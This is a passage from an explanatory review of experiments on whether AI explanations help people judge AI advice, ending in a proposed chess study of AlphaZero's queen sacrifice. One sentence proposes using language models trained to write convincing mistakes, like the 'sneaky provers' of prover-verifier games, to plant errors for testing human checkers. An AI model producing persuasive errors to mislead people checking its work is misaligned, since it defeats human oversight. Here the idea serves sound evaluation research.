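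They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which means accepting advice when the system is expected to do better than the person. In the invented example, a user who cannot spot the ten errors should accept all of the system's advice. A user who can recognise a difficult kind of case should override the system in those cases, as experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow.

Fok and Weld's definition is the better guide for users. Researchers who know the right answers should still report how often people accept the AI's correct answers and how often they accept its incorrect ones, because a single accuracy figure can't show whether people assessed the answers or simply went along with them.

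### What the main trials found

Much of the early research resembles the invented example. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in the studies that had found a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anyone who deferred to it more would have improved. In their own study of 1,626 people, they chose cases so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It was right on 84% of beer and book reviews, which participants labeled as positive or negative, and on 65% of law-test questions.

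On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which was better than the AI's own score. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced it, they scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, they tended to help when the AI was right and to hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

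The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to see, and participants may have learned to distrust it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its advice less often in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find a better one to improve their accuracy.

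*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

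Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more. Combining them improved performance when the person was better (g = 0.46) and worsened it when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for superhuman outputs, where the AI is better by definition.

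More recent trials use language models, which usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people and published their plan in advance. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so they could vary whether each one was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

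Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of right answers by less, but reduced acceptance of wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, so this result needs repeating with more material. An older experiment, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), found a similar imbalance. Every kind of explanation helped people recognise correct answers, but only some kinds helped them recognise wrong ones.

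In the largest recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

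But users who simply became more compliant would also produce larger gains over people working alone, as they did in the invented example. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, did not correct it for the number of comparisons, and warn that experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The result justifies more experiments that directly compare explained and unexplained advice, but it does not show that explanations help people judge advice.

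### Explanations that users can control

If people accept explanations passively, letting them experiment might help. *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024) tested this with two tasks that involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and one that involved classifying short biographies. Some participants saw fixed explanations. Others could change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

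On cases like those the AI had learned from, people with AI did worse than the AI alone, whichever kind of explanation they had. Liu also used unfamiliar cases, such as young defendants for a model trained on older ones. The AI was less accurate on these, and people with AI generally came closer to its performance. In the tasks about defendants, but not with the biographies, people were also less likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions on these cases. A study that uses only familiar cases may therefore miss the situations where a person is most useful.

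Understanding one model may also help people understand another. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) taught people how a model predicts heart disease and then introduced one that predicts diabetes. Their explanations described how each factor's weight changes between the two. For example, body mass index might count equally in both, while chest pain counts for more in heart disease. People given these explanations were best at matching the second model's decisions and recalling its factors, though the explanations took more mental effort. The study tested how well people understood the models, so it does not show that they would diagnose patients more accurately.

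### Empty explanations

Most experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, so any benefit might come from the extra attention that a message attracts, whatever it contains. To test for this, researchers can add a group that receives an empty, or *placebic*, explanation.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations on chess players recruited online. The players solved puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot safely move because it shields a more valuable one. Each player had up to ten practice puzzles and then five new test puzzles without help. During practice, a program recommended the right move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group saw it with an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third saw it with a useful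 one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

They scored each puzzle with this formula:

score = 1/√(moves × seconds)

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Every puzzle needed two moves. A player who made no mistakes would score 0.129 by finishing in 30 seconds and 0.102 by finishing in 48.

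During practice, the group given empty explanations, which contained no information, did significantly better than the group given none. On the test, the group given useful explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones. A researcher who looked only at the practice scores might have concluded that the empty explanations were the best of the three.

The players' ratings would not have corrected this mistake. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the program or their ratings of its explanations' quality. Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to please people more than none. They suspect the messages annoyed players because the rest of the screen blurred when one appeared.

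Players given useful explanations did not do significantly better on the test than players given none. Shymanski and colleagues discarded about 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, though the share was almost the same in each group. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 players. Shymanski and colleagues seem to have treated these attempts as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. About 30 people rated each version, so the study could also have missed a real difference in satisfaction. The design is still better than most, because it measures skill on unseen puzzles and includes an empty explanation.

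### Making answers cheaper to check

Explanations rarely improve decisions. Fok and Weld explain this by arguing that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes verifying the answer easier than solving the problem.

In their main example, an AI system claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the claim or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose solving a maze takes a minute and following a route takes five seconds. If the system draws routes for 100 solvable mazes and gets 90 right, a person can check every route and solve the other ten mazes in about 18 minutes, whereas solving all 100 would take 100 minutes. The person will then have a correct route for every maze, including the ten the system got wrong.

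Small changes to the question remove this advantage. If the question is whether the maze has a solution, a route that crosses a wall does not prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them is not enough, and Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only from seeing the shortest route to each exit.

Most explanations in earlier research highlighted influential words in a review or listed the factors behind a prediction about a defendant. These explanations may accurately describe what the model used, but unlike the maze route, they don't let a reader tell whether the answer is right.

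Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from 25 papers. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they may have known the results when they did. The links in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues provide independent support, because a source makes a factual claim easier to check.

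Fok and Weld's argument concerns decisions about individual cases, and they do not claim that explanations are useful only for checking. A mathematician who wants to reuse an idea from a Lean proof needs an explanation that passes a different test, such as whether the reader can then solve new cases.

### When no examiner knows the answer

All of these experiments relied on an answer key. Perhaps no one could write one for a superhuman output, so researchers need a substitute.

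| Method | Source of the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The researcher who inserted them | Real errors may look different |
| Less expert readers | Experts who mark their work | Experts must be able to solve the task |
| Exact checker | A program such as Lean | Only formal questions qualify |
| Delayed outcomes | Later events | Results are slow and partly due to chance |

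Researchers can test explanations by planting errors in them, which doesn't require an expert who understands the whole result. A researcher could take an explanation of a proof, alter some of the steps and ask readers to find them. Lean can confirm that the original steps were sound. The score has to account for false alarms, since a reader can find many errors by flagging almost every step. One way is to subtract the percentage of sound steps flagged from the percentage of altered steps flagged. If 20 steps are altered and 20 are not, a reader who flags 16 altered steps and 12 sound ones scores 20 percentage points. A reader who flags 10 altered steps and 1 sound one scores 45 and is the better judge. The planted errors should also be as persuasive as real ones, so a language model trained to write convincing mistakes, like the sneaky provers in the prover-verifier games, would be a better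 source than random changes.

Researchers can also recreate the gap between a reader and a superhuman system by giving people a task that is beyond them but not beyond experts. An AI system explains its answers, and experts mark the results. Some experiments, such as the one by Kirchner and colleagues, create the gap with a time limit instead. These experiments can show that a kind of explanation fails, because one that misleads beginners about a known subject is unlikely to do better when the subject is beyond experts too. Success is harder to extend to superhuman results, because their readers may lack an idea that nobody has put into words, whereas beginners lack ideas that experts can already name and teach.

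An exact checker, such as Lean or a chess endgame tablebase, can mark answers that no person could. It can't mark an explanation written in English, but researchers can give readers the explanation and then ask them questions whose answers the checker can mark. For instance, a researcher could show readers the altered versions of the Riemann hypothesis from *The Twenty Lines*, hide the effect of each change, and ask them to predict which changes make the statement false. Readers who had only memorised the explanation would struggle with changes it did not discuss.

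In medicine and other sciences, the correct answer may not be known until later. If a model finds a new sign of Alzheimer's disease, researchers can teach the sign to doctors and wait to see which patients develop the disease. The outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, but chance also affects outcomes, so small improvements are hard to detect. If an explanation raised the share of good outcomes from 50% to 55%, a study would need nearly 1,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

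Planted errors and an exact checker are the most practical choices for a new mathematical idea, and they work well together. Waiting for delayed outcomes is worthwhile when a wrong decision would harm people and no quicker test resembles the real task.

### Why conversations are hard to test

Everyone who reads a fixed text gets the same explanation, but in a conversation the user's replies help to create it. Kim and colleagues, who proposed agentic interpretability, describe the user as "entangled" in the method. A user who asks good questions gets a better explanation, so a high score may reflect the user as much as the model. The model's replies also vary, and a slight change in a question can lead to a different explanation.

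Researchers can compare conversation with a fixed text by randomly assigning people to one or the other. Finding out which part of a conversation helped is much harder. If users who asked about exceptions did better afterwards, they may have learned something by asking, or stronger students may have been more likely to ask.

To mark the user's predictions in the test that Kim and colleagues suggest, the researcher needs the model's classification of each new example. If the model can't supply one, the researcher has to measure a practical result instead, such as whether the player's rating improves. Neither test depends on how the conversation went, so researchers can use both to compare very different lessons.

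They also suggest using language models in place of people during development, because human trials are slow and expensive. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the language-model judge made the same yes-or-no predictions as people only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Explanations also raised the accuracy of the model judges by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people. The judges did not always guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, a developer who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

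Researchers can measure the value of adapting an explanation to the user by giving the transcript of each conversation to a second person with similar skill. Both people see the same words, but the explanation was adapted only to the first. If both do equally well on new cases, a good fixed text might have been enough.

### A study of one explanation

Suppose researchers want to test a written explanation of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, in which White must first provoke Black into moving a pawn to h6. Unlike the grandmaster study, theirs could include comparison groups. After a short test to confirm that 240 club players can't already find these moves, the researchers could divide them at random into three groups of 80.

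- The untaught group spends an hour on ordinary puzzles.
- The empty-explanation group spends the hour on 12 positions with AlphaZero's moves. The text beside each move contains only general praise.
- The taught group studies the same positions and moves with the real explanation, at about the same length.

The difference between the untaught and empty-explanation groups shows how much players learn from AlphaZero's moves alone. The difference between the empty-explanation and taught groups shows what the explanation adds. The empty and real explanations need to be the same length because longer text can raise confidence by itself.

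Everyone then plays 20 unseen positions without help. The sacrifice works in ten of them and fails in the other ten, which look similar but have a crucial difference, such as a pawn still on h7. A player who has only learned to sacrifice queens will get half right. Several strong engines should agree on every answer, and the researchers should accept any move that is equally good.

Next, the players see 20 more positions with a program's advice, which is wrong in six. The researchers record how much right and wrong advice each group accepts, and how confident the players are each time. Six errors in 20 is far more than a good program would make, and players who notice this may become unusually careful. But with a realistic error rate of 2%, most players would see no wrong advice. So the researchers should spread the errors out and treat the result as an optimistic estimate of how many errors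 people would catch in practice.

Each group needs 63 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points, if players' scores typically differ from the average by 20 points. Starting with 80 per group allows about a fifth to drop out before a retest a month later, which uses new positions. The researchers should choose and publish the main comparison before they begin, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

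A month is long enough for players to forget a phrase they repeated without understanding. If the taught group does better than the empty-explanation group on the day of the lesson but only equally well at the retest, the explanation helped players during the lesson but didn't leave them able to use the idea in their own games.
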